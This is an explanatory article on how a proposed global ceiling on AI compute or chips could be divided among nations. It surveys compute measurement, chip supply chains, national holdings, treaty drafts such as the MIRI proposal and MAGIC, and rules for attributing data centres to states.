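# Dividing a global limit on AI compute or chips among nations

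## AI compute, the chips that supply it, and the idea of a world ceiling

AI compute is the calculating capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A world ceiling on AI compute would be a maximum, agreed among states, on how much the whole world may use, hold or produce. Once the world reaches that maximum, more for one state means less for the others, so somebody has to decide how much each state gets. No such ceiling is in force, because the principles, recommendations and summit declarations that make up international AI policy are not binding, as The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* notes. No one appears to have published a detailed scheme of national shares either, but the material for one is scattered across AI policy, American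 export rules and older agreements on emissions, naval arms and seabed mining.

### Training, running and the units of compute

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, compute, and people who know how to combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into two phases. During development, computers train the model by processing a very large body of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. During deployment, the finished model answers requests. Answering a request is called inference, and it takes far less compute than training, but a popular service handles so many requests that inference uses more compute in total. Amazon's cloud division estimated that 90% of its workload was inference, and Nvidia, the largest designer of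 AI chips, put the figure at 80% to 90%. Both estimates date from 2021 or earlier, so they are only a rough guide to the present split. More recently, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, judged that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI laboratories. Most AI chips can do both training and inference, so a limit on chips meant to restrict the training of new models would also leave less compute for people who use existing ones.

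Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. They measure the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 16-bit precision, according to the conversions in Epoch AI's list of computing clusters. A hundred thousand H100s at full rated speed would therefore need about twelve days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A United States executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above that size. Real chips fall well short of their rated speed, so the run would take longer. Fewer chips could complete the same run if given more time.

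Chips differ too much in power for a simple count to mean much, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the usual method, which is dividing a chip's peak operations per second at 8-bit precision by the H100's. United States export rules instead use total processing performance (TPP), which is speed multiplied by the bit length of the operations. A rule that American officials were drafting in November 2026 has a threshold of 12 million TPP. According to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, TechCrunch equates that with about 750 H100s, or about 16,000 TPP per H100.

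Both measures count arithmetic and leave out memory and the links between chips, on which inference depends heavily. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Two states with equal holdings in H100-equivalents could therefore differ considerably in how many models they can run, so negotiators would have reason to debate which unit to use before discussing each state's share.

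### Why compute is easier to limit than data or algorithms

Later writers mostly take the case for governing AI through compute from Sastry and colleagues. Data and algorithms are information. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and its owner can do little to stop them. In the 1970s, for example, the United States government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object with a finite capacity, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once.

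This makes compute detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a large grid connection. Compute is also excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, even if only by unplugging it. Inspectors can count chips and read their specifications, whereas nobody has a good measure of a country's research talent. Very few companies can make the chips, so a government that wants to control the supply has only a few places to watch.

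Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the weak points. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what it calculates, and most large data centres hold ordinary computers. A determined state could also build underground, at extra expense. Algorithms improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, and some specialised models with dangerous uses need little compute to begin with. A fixed ceiling on compute would therefore limit AI's abilities less over time. Any division among states faces a further difficulty, because the share would belong to a government, but whoever holds the chips, usually a company, has the power to exclude others from using them.

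### Who makes the chips

American companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) design most AI chips. Nvidia's products supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all of these designs, mainly in Taiwan, though it is investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to make the finest features. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds these machines, and it depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. High-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Cloud operators fill data centres with chips and rent out the capacity; the American firms Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this market outside China.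 China has a separate and much smaller supply chain around Huawei, whose Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of the AI chips of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

AI chips often end up outside the countries that make them. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that South Korea is home to two of the three main memory makers but has no publicly known major AI cluster in operation. Shares proportional to each state's present compute would therefore leave South Korea with very little, although a ceiling on chip production could hardly work without its cooperation.

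### Where the compute is

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put world AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. Each country's share is harder to estimate because no authority keeps a register. Epoch AI has produced two kinds of estimate. The older one adds up the performance of the large clusters it could identify. The newer one, published in October 2026, tracks chips through customs records and adds domestic production. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) use a third measure, a country's stock of AI processors weighted by the effectiveness of each, and give only the ratio between the two largest holders. The table's ratios for Epoch AI were calculated by dividing its national estimates.

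| Estimate | What it counts | Date | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, clusters | Performance of known GPU clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 5 to 1 |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan | Weighted stock of AI processors | April 2026 | Not given | Not given | 9 to 1 up to 12 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Compute that ended up in each country since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 7 to 1 |

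The American share is the most certain of these numbers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also put it at almost three-quarters of advanced clusters in May 2025, and the customs method gives a similar figure. China's share is much less certain. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the cluster figures for China as lower bounds, since coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Both later estimates point to a smaller Chinese share, although fuller counts would be expected to find more Chinese compute. The United States may have built faster in the meantime, or the publicly known clusters may be a poor sample of the total stock.

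Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all Chinese compute. That median implies a Chinese total of about 2 million. If the legally acquired and domestic part is fixed at 1.3 million and only the smuggled part varies, China's total is between about 1.6 and 2.9 million, or 9% to 17% of the Stanford world figure. This is rough arithmetic on estimates from different sources, but it suggests that under a rule based on present holdings, China's entitlement could be nearly twice as large under the highest smuggling estimate as under the lowest. Estimates of domestic output also vary widely. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis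 put the figure at about 800,000.

All other countries together hold the remaining 18% or so, according to the customs-based estimate. The European Union has less than 5%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves the AI developer Anthropic. Germany, Japan and France, which once ranked high in scientific supercomputing, are now marginal. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no known major cluster in operation.

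These figures show where the machines are, but many clusters serve customers remotely through the cloud, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes about its own national figures. National shares would also be different if compute were counted by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Any such map also goes out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips, nearly an eighth of the Stanford total. Planned construction could also greatly change the distribution. Epoch AI lists a five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi in 2030 and very roughly estimates its capacity at 20 million H100-equivalents, more than the Stanford total for the whole world.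 The United Arab Emirates would do far better under a ceiling based on measurements from 2031 than under one based on measurements from today.

### Two reasons for a ceiling

The first reason is safety. Some people fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it and want to slow it down. Sastry and colleagues describe a simple way to do so, which is to limit the amount of AI compute that manufacturers may produce each year. The quota would cap what anyone could devote to AI and slow the growth of computing use, which might give safety work time to catch up. Sastry and colleagues do not recommend it outright, and they list substantial drawbacks. Chip prices would rise, which would be hardest on buyers who already struggle to pay. Chipmakers would probably lose profits and fight the measure. Investment in new plants would drop, and this would be slow to reverse if governments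 later wanted more chips. A quota would also give governments no way to choose who gets the chips, so the chips would go to the buyers who could pay the higher prices.

A more drastic version appeared in October 2026 in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, where members of an interdisciplinary research group propose stopping production of chips that can train models while allowing chips that can only run approved ones. They think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They argue that it is feasible because an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to train a model well beyond the current frontier, and would have to pass them off as an ordinary commercial fleet throughout. They are arguing for their own report, and the argument weakens as algorithms improve.

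Safety is also the reason the ceiling would have to cover the world. If one company or country slows down alone, its rivals need not follow, and it may lose its position for little gain in safety. Sastry and colleagues see a rule that binds everyone as one solution but doubt that rival blocs would accept it. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) explains the same game theory for a general audience and adds that many people want a slowdown for more ordinary reasons, such as lost jobs, electricity use and the concentration of wealth.

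The second reason is the balance of power. Phillips-Robins and Tan argue that a country with more compute can do more research, serve more customers and exert more influence over how others use AI, and that large stocks of even second-rate chips could power military systems and intelligence analysis. A state that expects to fall behind might therefore accept a limit on itself in return for a limit on its rival, as naval powers did between the world wars. For the leading state, the same reasoning is more often an argument against a ceiling. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that when President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, he said that America must stay ahead of China.

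The safety argument for a ceiling mainly concerns total compute, because halving the world's compute would slow AI development whether the cuts were made in Texas or Inner Mongolia. The balance-of-power argument concerns how much compute each country has relative to others. Those ratios can stay constant while the total grows without limit, which is roughly what Phillips-Robins and Tan recommend for American chip exports. Governments could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about each country's share.

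## Which kinds of ceiling have to be divided

Governments would have to negotiate shares under some ceilings but not others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites two nuclear treaties as precedents for limits on AI, one of each kind. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep every underground nuclear test below 150 kilotons. A Soviet test didn't reduce what the Americans could test, so there was nothing to divide. The START treaty of 1991 limited totals, so negotiators had to settle how many warheads each side could deploy (6,000). A ceiling on AI compute could work either way, depending on what it limits.

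| What the ceiling limits | What inspectors would count | Does one state's use leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one training run | FLOP spent on a single model | No |
| Training compute per year | FLOP of all training runs in the world that year | Yes |
| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents in existence | Yes |
| Chip production | H100-equivalents manufactured in a year | Yes |
| Rate of growth | Percentage increase over a baseline | Yes if one rate applies to the world total; no if each state has its own |

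Each "yes" holds only once the world has reached the limit.

### Limits on a single training run

The best-known treaty drafts limit the size of each training run. Despite its title, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would limit the compute used to develop each AI system, not the world's total. States would prohibit any system, civilian or military, that took more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to develop, and would regulate systems above 10<sup>21</sup>. They would review the upper limit at least once a year, and Miotti expects it to fall as training becomes more efficient. Both limits would be the same for every state.

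Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than humans. They too would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a state would have to report in advance and let inspectors monitor the work. Smaller runs would need no permission. Some models near the state of the art in mid-2025 had used only slightly more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>), and between 50 and 100 models had already passed that threshold. People could keep using these older models, but could use no more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train them further.

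*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them name compute thresholds, and the MIRI draft's is the lowest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and *A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and co-authors, would both set the ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Aguirre also wants a limit on how fast AI systems may operate, which Koopmanschap and Barten record as 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, roughly the rated speed of 100,000 H100s.

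A limit on the hardware that each user may own works similarly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers a cap per actor of 5,000 trillion operations a second, which would allow five H100s. Applied to companies or laboratories, the cap would not limit the world total, because anyone can found another laboratory, but applied to states it would give each country an equal share.

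### From chips to yearly compute

How much a per-run limit leaves unlimited follows from a simple formula:

yearly compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds in a year

Utilisation is the fraction of their rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. For 100,000 H100s at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, the result is

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.26 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a year.

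A per-run limit does not bound total compute. The owner of those 100,000 H100s could complete more than 1,200 runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year without breaking Miotti's limit or MIRI's. Under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>, the owner could complete about 126 runs at the limit, and under 10<sup>27</sup>, one. Those chips are less than 1% of the Stanford estimate of world compute. If all 17.1 million H100-equivalents were used only for training, they could complete over 200,000 runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a year, and more each year as companies installed new chips.

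A limit on a country's total compute still allows very large training runs. A state with a share of 100,000 H100s could use a year's compute to train one model, which would be more than 1,200 times the size that Miotti would allow. Governments that fear dangerous models would therefore want a per-run limit even if they had also agreed on shares. A per-run limit would do less for governments that fear falling behind, because the United States would keep its 72% of the world's chips and could use them for everything except the largest runs.

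An equal limit can still favour some states in practice. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s need about 29 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025, so the chips for such a run would cost roughly $31 million, which many governments could afford. Every state would have the same right to attempt a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but very few would have the chips, because it would occupy 100,000 H100s for more than nine months.

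The answer also depends on how negotiators count an operation. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. With 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the chip's speed, and 40% utilisation, the same hardware would take about five years.

### Ceilings on the total

A ceiling on yearly training compute would fit the safety argument best, because it would leave people free to use existing models. Inspectors would have to add up every training run in the world, so they would first need to know what counts as training. Scher and colleagues define it broadly, as any process that adjusts a model's weights, including later fine-tuning and learning by trial and error. The same chips can train models and run them, so a state near its limit would be tempted to report training as inference. None of the thresholds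 that Koopmanschap and Barten list is a yearly total, but Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a tool, intended as a check on large training runs, that could enforce one. Each chip would perform a fixed number of operations and then stop until an authority issued a new licence. If the authority issued licences only up to a world total, it would have to decide which countries' chips got them, and the total would include inference unless the chips could distinguish it from training.

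Chips are easier to count than operations. A ceiling on the stock of chips would cover all uses of AI, which would make it simpler to check but more burdensome. States with equal holdings could still get different amounts of compute. A state that ran its chips at 50% utilisation would get a quarter more from the same share than one that ran them at 40%. A stock ceiling would also require a rule on whether the space freed when a state retires an old chip belongs to that state or returns to the common pool.

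The most explicit plan for national quotas is for a ceiling on production. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that countries or blocs allocate production quotas to their own chipmakers and coordinate these quotas through an international agreement or an alliance of producers. Governments could adjust the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed. One model is the United States Drug Enforcement Administration, which gives drug manufacturers annual quotas for controlled substances based on expected legitimate use. The other is OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting states, whose members coordinate their output. Only OPEC involves dividing production among countries. Al Ramiah and colleagues give no formula for the size of each country's quota. They name the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of participants, but not China, where Huawei makes AI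 chips.

Production quotas would also divide chip production among countries without determining who gets the chips. Taiwan, where TSMC does most of its manufacturing, could receive most of the quota and still export almost everything it made. Dividing the chips themselves would require a second rule on who may buy them. Al Ramiah and colleagues separately propose that an international council decide which buyers may receive advanced chips and how many. Even together, the two rules would leave existing chips where they are. A complete stop to production, like the halt on training chips that Mint's contributors propose, would leave no quota to divide, but it would also preserve today's unequal holdings until the chips wore out.

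A uniform limit on growth is a form of grandfathering, the rule that gives each party a share in proportion to what it already holds, though it looks like the mildest of the five. If every state could expand its stock by 20% a year, one state's expansion would take nothing from another's, and no treaty would have to list shares. Based on the Stanford total and Epoch AI's customs-based percentages, the United States could add about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in the first year, which is more than China's present stock. China could add about 340,000, and a country with no chips could add none. If the 20% applied to the world total instead, states would have to divide about 3.4 million new H100-equivalents in the first year, and could give more of them to countries that have few.

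### Who keeps the chips under the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues set no national shares, but their proposed agreement does regulate who may hold chips. It covers any connected set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Within 120 days, each state would have to list all such clusters and move them into facilities open to inspection. The chips could remain privately owned. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. An international technical body could tell a state to put its chips into fewer places, and inspectors could require chips to stay switched off if there was no reliable way to check how they were used.

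The agreement sets no maximum on how many chips a compliant member may own, so the United States could go on buying chips faster than everyone else. Members could sell chips to one another with a presumption of approval. The draft's article on production stops output only at plants that inspectors cannot monitor and gives no figure for the others, although Koopmanschap and Barten list production caps among the draft's measures. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reserves for members any chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Sales to non-members carry a presumption of refusal, which in effect gives non-members a ceiling close to zero.

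Inside the agreement, power would depend mostly on who gives permission. In Scher and colleagues' version, the executive council begins with the United States and China, and each has a veto. Both would have to agree before any member could transfer chipmaking equipment to another, so they would largely decide which countries could build a chip industry. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to give written approval for every run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A French laboratory would need both approvals for a run that 16 H100s could finish in little more than a week. The version on the book's website spreads these powers across a 15-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten for elected members, and most decisions need only a majority. Neither version assigns smaller states a quantity of compute, but they would still have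 good reason to care which one they signed.

### One jointly run facility

States could avoid dividing the largest training runs by carrying them out together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international institution as the only place where anyone could train models with more than a set amount of compute (it suggests 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Members would require cloud companies to block larger runs at home and would restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. The paper compares the facility to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which also concentrates a scarce resource, its collider, in one place for members to share.

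The main argument for a single project is that checking a finished model comes too late, because a system may acquire dangerous abilities during training. With no competitor to beat, the project's researchers could begin with models no more capable than existing ones, try to prove them safe, and stop if they could not. Countries with few chips would also gain some influence over a technology they could not hope to shape by racing.

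Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though with some loss of security and control. They also see a conflict between including everyone and keeping the work secret, and suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced research. States would still have to agree on whose scientists take part, who hosts the site and who governs it, which revives much of the original dispute. Hausenloy and colleagues mention Singapore as a possible host and leave political feasibility aside.

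A more basic objection concerns the exemption in Miotti's *Taking control* (2023), which allows only MAGIC to develop systems above the upper threshold. If such systems are dangerous because nobody knows how to control them, they remain dangerous when an international body builds them. Scher and colleagues argue along these lines, saying that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, can yet make advanced AI reliably follow human values. They mention a globally monitored development project only as one of the possible conditions for ending their proposed ban, alongside a record of solving safety problems over years.

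Defenders of MAGIC can reply that researchers may need to study powerful systems somewhere, and that a project without rivals is the most likely to stop in time. This argument has some merit, but it assumes that the project could recognise a safe system, and Miotti writes that AI experts do not know how to demonstrate safety in practice. MAGIC's exemption would also put the world's most capable systems in one place. A government that distrusted the facility's managers or its host country would be accepting a limit that did not bind them. Scher and colleagues propose a narrower exemption, which depends on what a model is for and gives no institution a general right to exceed the limit. Their technical body could authorise runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

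### Sharing access and benefits

States could also leave the chips where they are and share what they produce. In a one-sentence article of Miotti's treaty draft, states promise to work in good faith towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first results to be scientific, such as extensions of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. Once researchers have such a result, giving it to one more country costs almost nothing, so nobody needs to ration it. If safe general systems later automated a large part of the economy, there would also be profits to divide. Hausenloy and colleagues ask that these be distributed equitably but propose no rule for doing so.

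Access to computing power falls somewhere between the two. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a "compute bank", a central pool of computing power for remote users, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage countries to join their agreement. A country could then use AI in its schools and hospitals without building a data centre, and inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. But time on a chip is limited, unlike a published protein structure. When demand exceeded capacity, the operator would have to choose whose work to run first, and members would have to negotiate shares of machine time instead of shares of chips. The operator could also cut a country off. A health ministry might accept that risk in return for cheap access, but a defence ministry probably would not, so shared access would be least useful to governments mainly concerned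 with the balance of power.

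## Whose compute it is when private firms make and own it

A government that accepted a share of a global limit on AI compute would be promising to limit machines that mostly belong to companies. Most resources that states have divided before had a fixed location. An oil field lies under a state's territory before anyone drills, and a coastal state decides who may fish in the waters off its shore. But an American company may design a chip, a Taiwanese one may make it, and the buyer can install it in any country with enough electricity and move it later.

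### What a state controls instead of the chips

International law gives the people of a territory the first claim to its natural resources. *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1803* (1962) declared that peoples and nations have a right to permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth, which they must exercise for national development and the well-being of the population. Eighty-seven states voted in favour, two voted against and twelve abstained. According to the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*, the resolution grew out of the Assembly's work on financing development in poorer countries and on the right to self-determination. A later Assembly resolution, *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources*, refers to resources both on land and in the sea.

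A country can claim its copper and quartz under this principle, but not a data centre full of imported machines. The host government has only its ordinary powers over what people do on its territory, and other governments have powers over the companies involved. The most important of these powers cover building permits, electricity, operating licences, exports and company law.

The country that hosts a data centre controls its permits, electricity and licences. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), describe territorial jurisdiction as the most enforceable kind, and every state has it, large or small. A government could require auditors to certify a developer's algorithms and data before a local data centre began a training run. Norway already requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. A government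 can also refuse a grid connection, and companies know how much they depend on one. Yew, Creasey and colleagues recount in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) that Nvidia's chief executive has pressed Japan to build more generating capacity for AI.

The countries that supply the hardware issue export licences, and governments used them on computers long before modern AI. In the 1980s American officials argued for years over whether India could buy a supercomputer. The Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union, but the Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* (2025) recounts the dispute and points out a weakness of export control: the exporter cannot recall a chip once it has arrived. A company can, however, end remote access at any time. Governments can also use export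 licences in bargaining. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes an American agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, on security conditions that the two sides were still working out.

The laws a state applies to its own companies reach furthest. Under the Cloud Act of 2018, American law enforcement agencies can issue warrants for data that an American company holds in any country, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues think China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that international law lets a state claim jurisdiction over its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act, as well as over what happens on its territory. Two or three governments may therefore have a valid claim over the same data centre. Which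 one prevails depends on its power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the states.

The history of oil suggests that a host country's formal claim may give it little control. Yew and colleagues recount that little about the Iraq Petroleum Company was Iraqi except the location of the oil. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company responded to political disputes with formulas for calculating royalties, which kept negotiations technical and left British control intact. New contracts in the 1970s gave producing states better terms on paper, but states that could not examine a company's operations still had little real authority over it. Yew and colleagues see the same risk when American firms sell "sovereign" data centres and cloud services to foreign governments. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* is slightly more positive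 about these products, finding that they give governments more control over infrastructure and data but often only rearrange their dependence on the supplier.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Foreign oil companies came to extract a resource the country already had, whereas AI companies offer to bring the resource with them. Host governments therefore have less to bargain with than oil states such as Iran had, because oil companies could not move the oil fields to another country.

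### Five ways to count the same cluster

Since several states can have some control over a data centre, a treaty would need an attribution rule to determine whose share it counts against. Negotiators could choose the state where the data centre stands, the home state of its owner, the home state of whoever uses it, the state where the chip's designer is based, or the state where the chip was made. Suppose an American cloud company owns 10,000 H100s in Malaysia and rents them all to a French AI developer. Nvidia designed the chips in the United States, and TSMC made them in Taiwan.

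| Attribution rule | Whose share the cluster uses up | How the parties could shift the count |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the data centre | Malaysia | Build in, or move the chips to, a country with share to spare |
| Nationality of the owner | United States | Sell the cluster to a foreign company and rent it back |
| Nationality of the user | France | Rent through a subsidiary or reseller in another country |
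| Country of chip design | United States | Buy chips from a foreign designer, or move the design company |
| Country of fabrication | Taiwan | Make the next batch in Arizona, Japan or Germany |

**Location** is the easiest of these to check, because inspectors can visit the building. Counting by location favors France and the United States in this example, because the French developer trains its model without using any of France's share and the American company collects the rent without using any of America's. If Malaysia's share were 50,000 H100s, the chips in the building would use up a fifth of it. Malaysia would get jobs, investment and some regulatory control in return, but would also have to supply the electricity, water and land.

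A location rule would therefore create a market in hosting. A country with cheap power and few AI companies could fill its share with foreign customers' machines, much as Panama and Liberia earn money by registering foreign ships. Distance would not prevent this for training. Interviewees told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers could usually send training jobs to American data centres without much loss of performance. Distance matters more for services such as voice assistants, where users notice the delay. Small states might welcome the trade, but negotiators who had given Malaysia a share so that Malaysians could use AI might find that most of the benefit had gone abroad.

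If chips were counted by **ownership**, all 10,000 would count against America's limit, and Malaysia and France could use them without any counting against their own. This seems fairer to the host, but Malaysia could lose the data centre. Once the United States had reached its limit, the US government would have reason to tell its companies to put their remaining chips at home, where they would bring American jobs and tax revenue.

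The rule also needs a definition of the owner. A bank may hold the legal title, a cloud company may run the machines and a parent company in a third country may control the cloud company. If only the title counted, the American firm could sell the cluster to a Singaporean fund and lease it back. America's count would fall by 10,000 even though the cluster had not moved. Lawyers have ways to establish who controls an asset regardless of who holds the title, and the European Union is debating one. The International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) reports that 25 chief executives of European cloud companies want the planned EU law on cloud and AI to include ownership and "effective control" tests like those of the European Defence Fund. Their companies compete with American firms, so the tests would help them. Governments would have similar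 interests in how a treaty defined control. Some American export rules use the location of a company's headquarters for a related purpose.

Assigning compute to the country that **uses** it comes closest to tracking who benefits. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* describes Kenyan start-ups whose staff work at night because overseas capacity is cheaper then. This work would count against Kenya's share under a user rule but not under a location rule, so a user rule would mean Kenya needed a share even though it had no large data centre.

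This rule would require a unit that measures use over time. If the French developer rented the cluster for three months and a Malaysian bank rented it for the other nine, France would have used 2,500 H100-years and Malaysia 7,500. That suits a ceiling on yearly compute but not a ceiling on the stock of chips, because a company could build up a large reserve of unrented chips without using any state's share. The term "user" is also ambiguous. If the French developer's model answers questions for customers in India, either France or India could be the user. The ambiguity matters because most AI compute probably goes to answering requests.

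Companies would have some influence over which country their compute is assigned to. In a 2024 complaint, the privacy group noyb accused Microsoft of avoiding its duties under data protection law by treating a school as the party in control of pupils' data, although the school could not see or direct what Microsoft did with it. Yew and colleagues use the case to show that cloud companies can write contracts that place legal responsibility on the customer. Under a user rule, an American cloud company would have reason to record as much of its work as possible under foreign customers' names.

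Assigning chips by **design**, to the country where the company that designed them is based, would count most of the world's AI compute against the United States' share. A state would gain by buying from Huawei, since those chips would count against China's share. The US government could also decide, by managing its own share, whether a hospital in Brazil could add a server. Few governments would accept this. A design company is also easier to relocate than a factory, because it consists mostly of people, software and legal rights.

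Counting chips by **place of fabrication** would assign almost all of those made outside China to Taiwan. This would suit a limit on production, but it would give TSMC a strong incentive to move more of its output abroad. Negotiators would also have to choose which manufacturing step counts, since an H100 combines a processor from Taiwan with memory that may come from South Korea. Taiwan's political status might be a bigger obstacle than either of these. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China, and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it is unclear who would sign the treaty for Taiwan, even though it would have the largest total.

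A state would want a low chip count only after the shares are fixed. If shares are to follow present holdings, each state would want a high count while negotiators measure those holdings. A baseline measured by location would count toward Malaysia's share 10,000 chips that an American company owns there, and Malaysia would keep that share even if the company later moved the chips to Indonesia. The American government would prefer to measure the baseline by ownership and later use by location. Its companies' foreign data centres would then raise its own share but count against the shares of the countries that host them. A treaty would need to use one rule for both the baseline and later use, or at least explain why it did not.

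### Who hosts AI compute and who owns it

The more often the host, the owner and the supplier belong to different countries, the more the choice of rule matters. The main evidence on how often they do comes from two studies of cloud computing by researchers at the University of Oxford.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues did the earlier one, a census of six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. These companies divide their data centres into "cloud regions", each a group of connected data centres near a city. In October 2023 the researchers used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to list every region and record which Nvidia chips customers could rent there. They left out Google's own TPU chips. They also interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies.

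The researchers found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, and 101 of the regions, in 30 countries, offered AI chips. China had 27 of these and the United States 22, but the American regions had much better chips. Eight offered the H100, which was otherwise available in only one region, in the Netherlands. The researchers called a country part of the "Compute North" if it had at least one region with an H100 or an A100 (Nvidia's leading chip of 2020), the chips best suited to training. Besides the United States and China, 15 countries qualified, including France. Another 13 had only the V100 from 2017, which is better suited to running models, and formed the "Compute South". No other country had such cloud compute.

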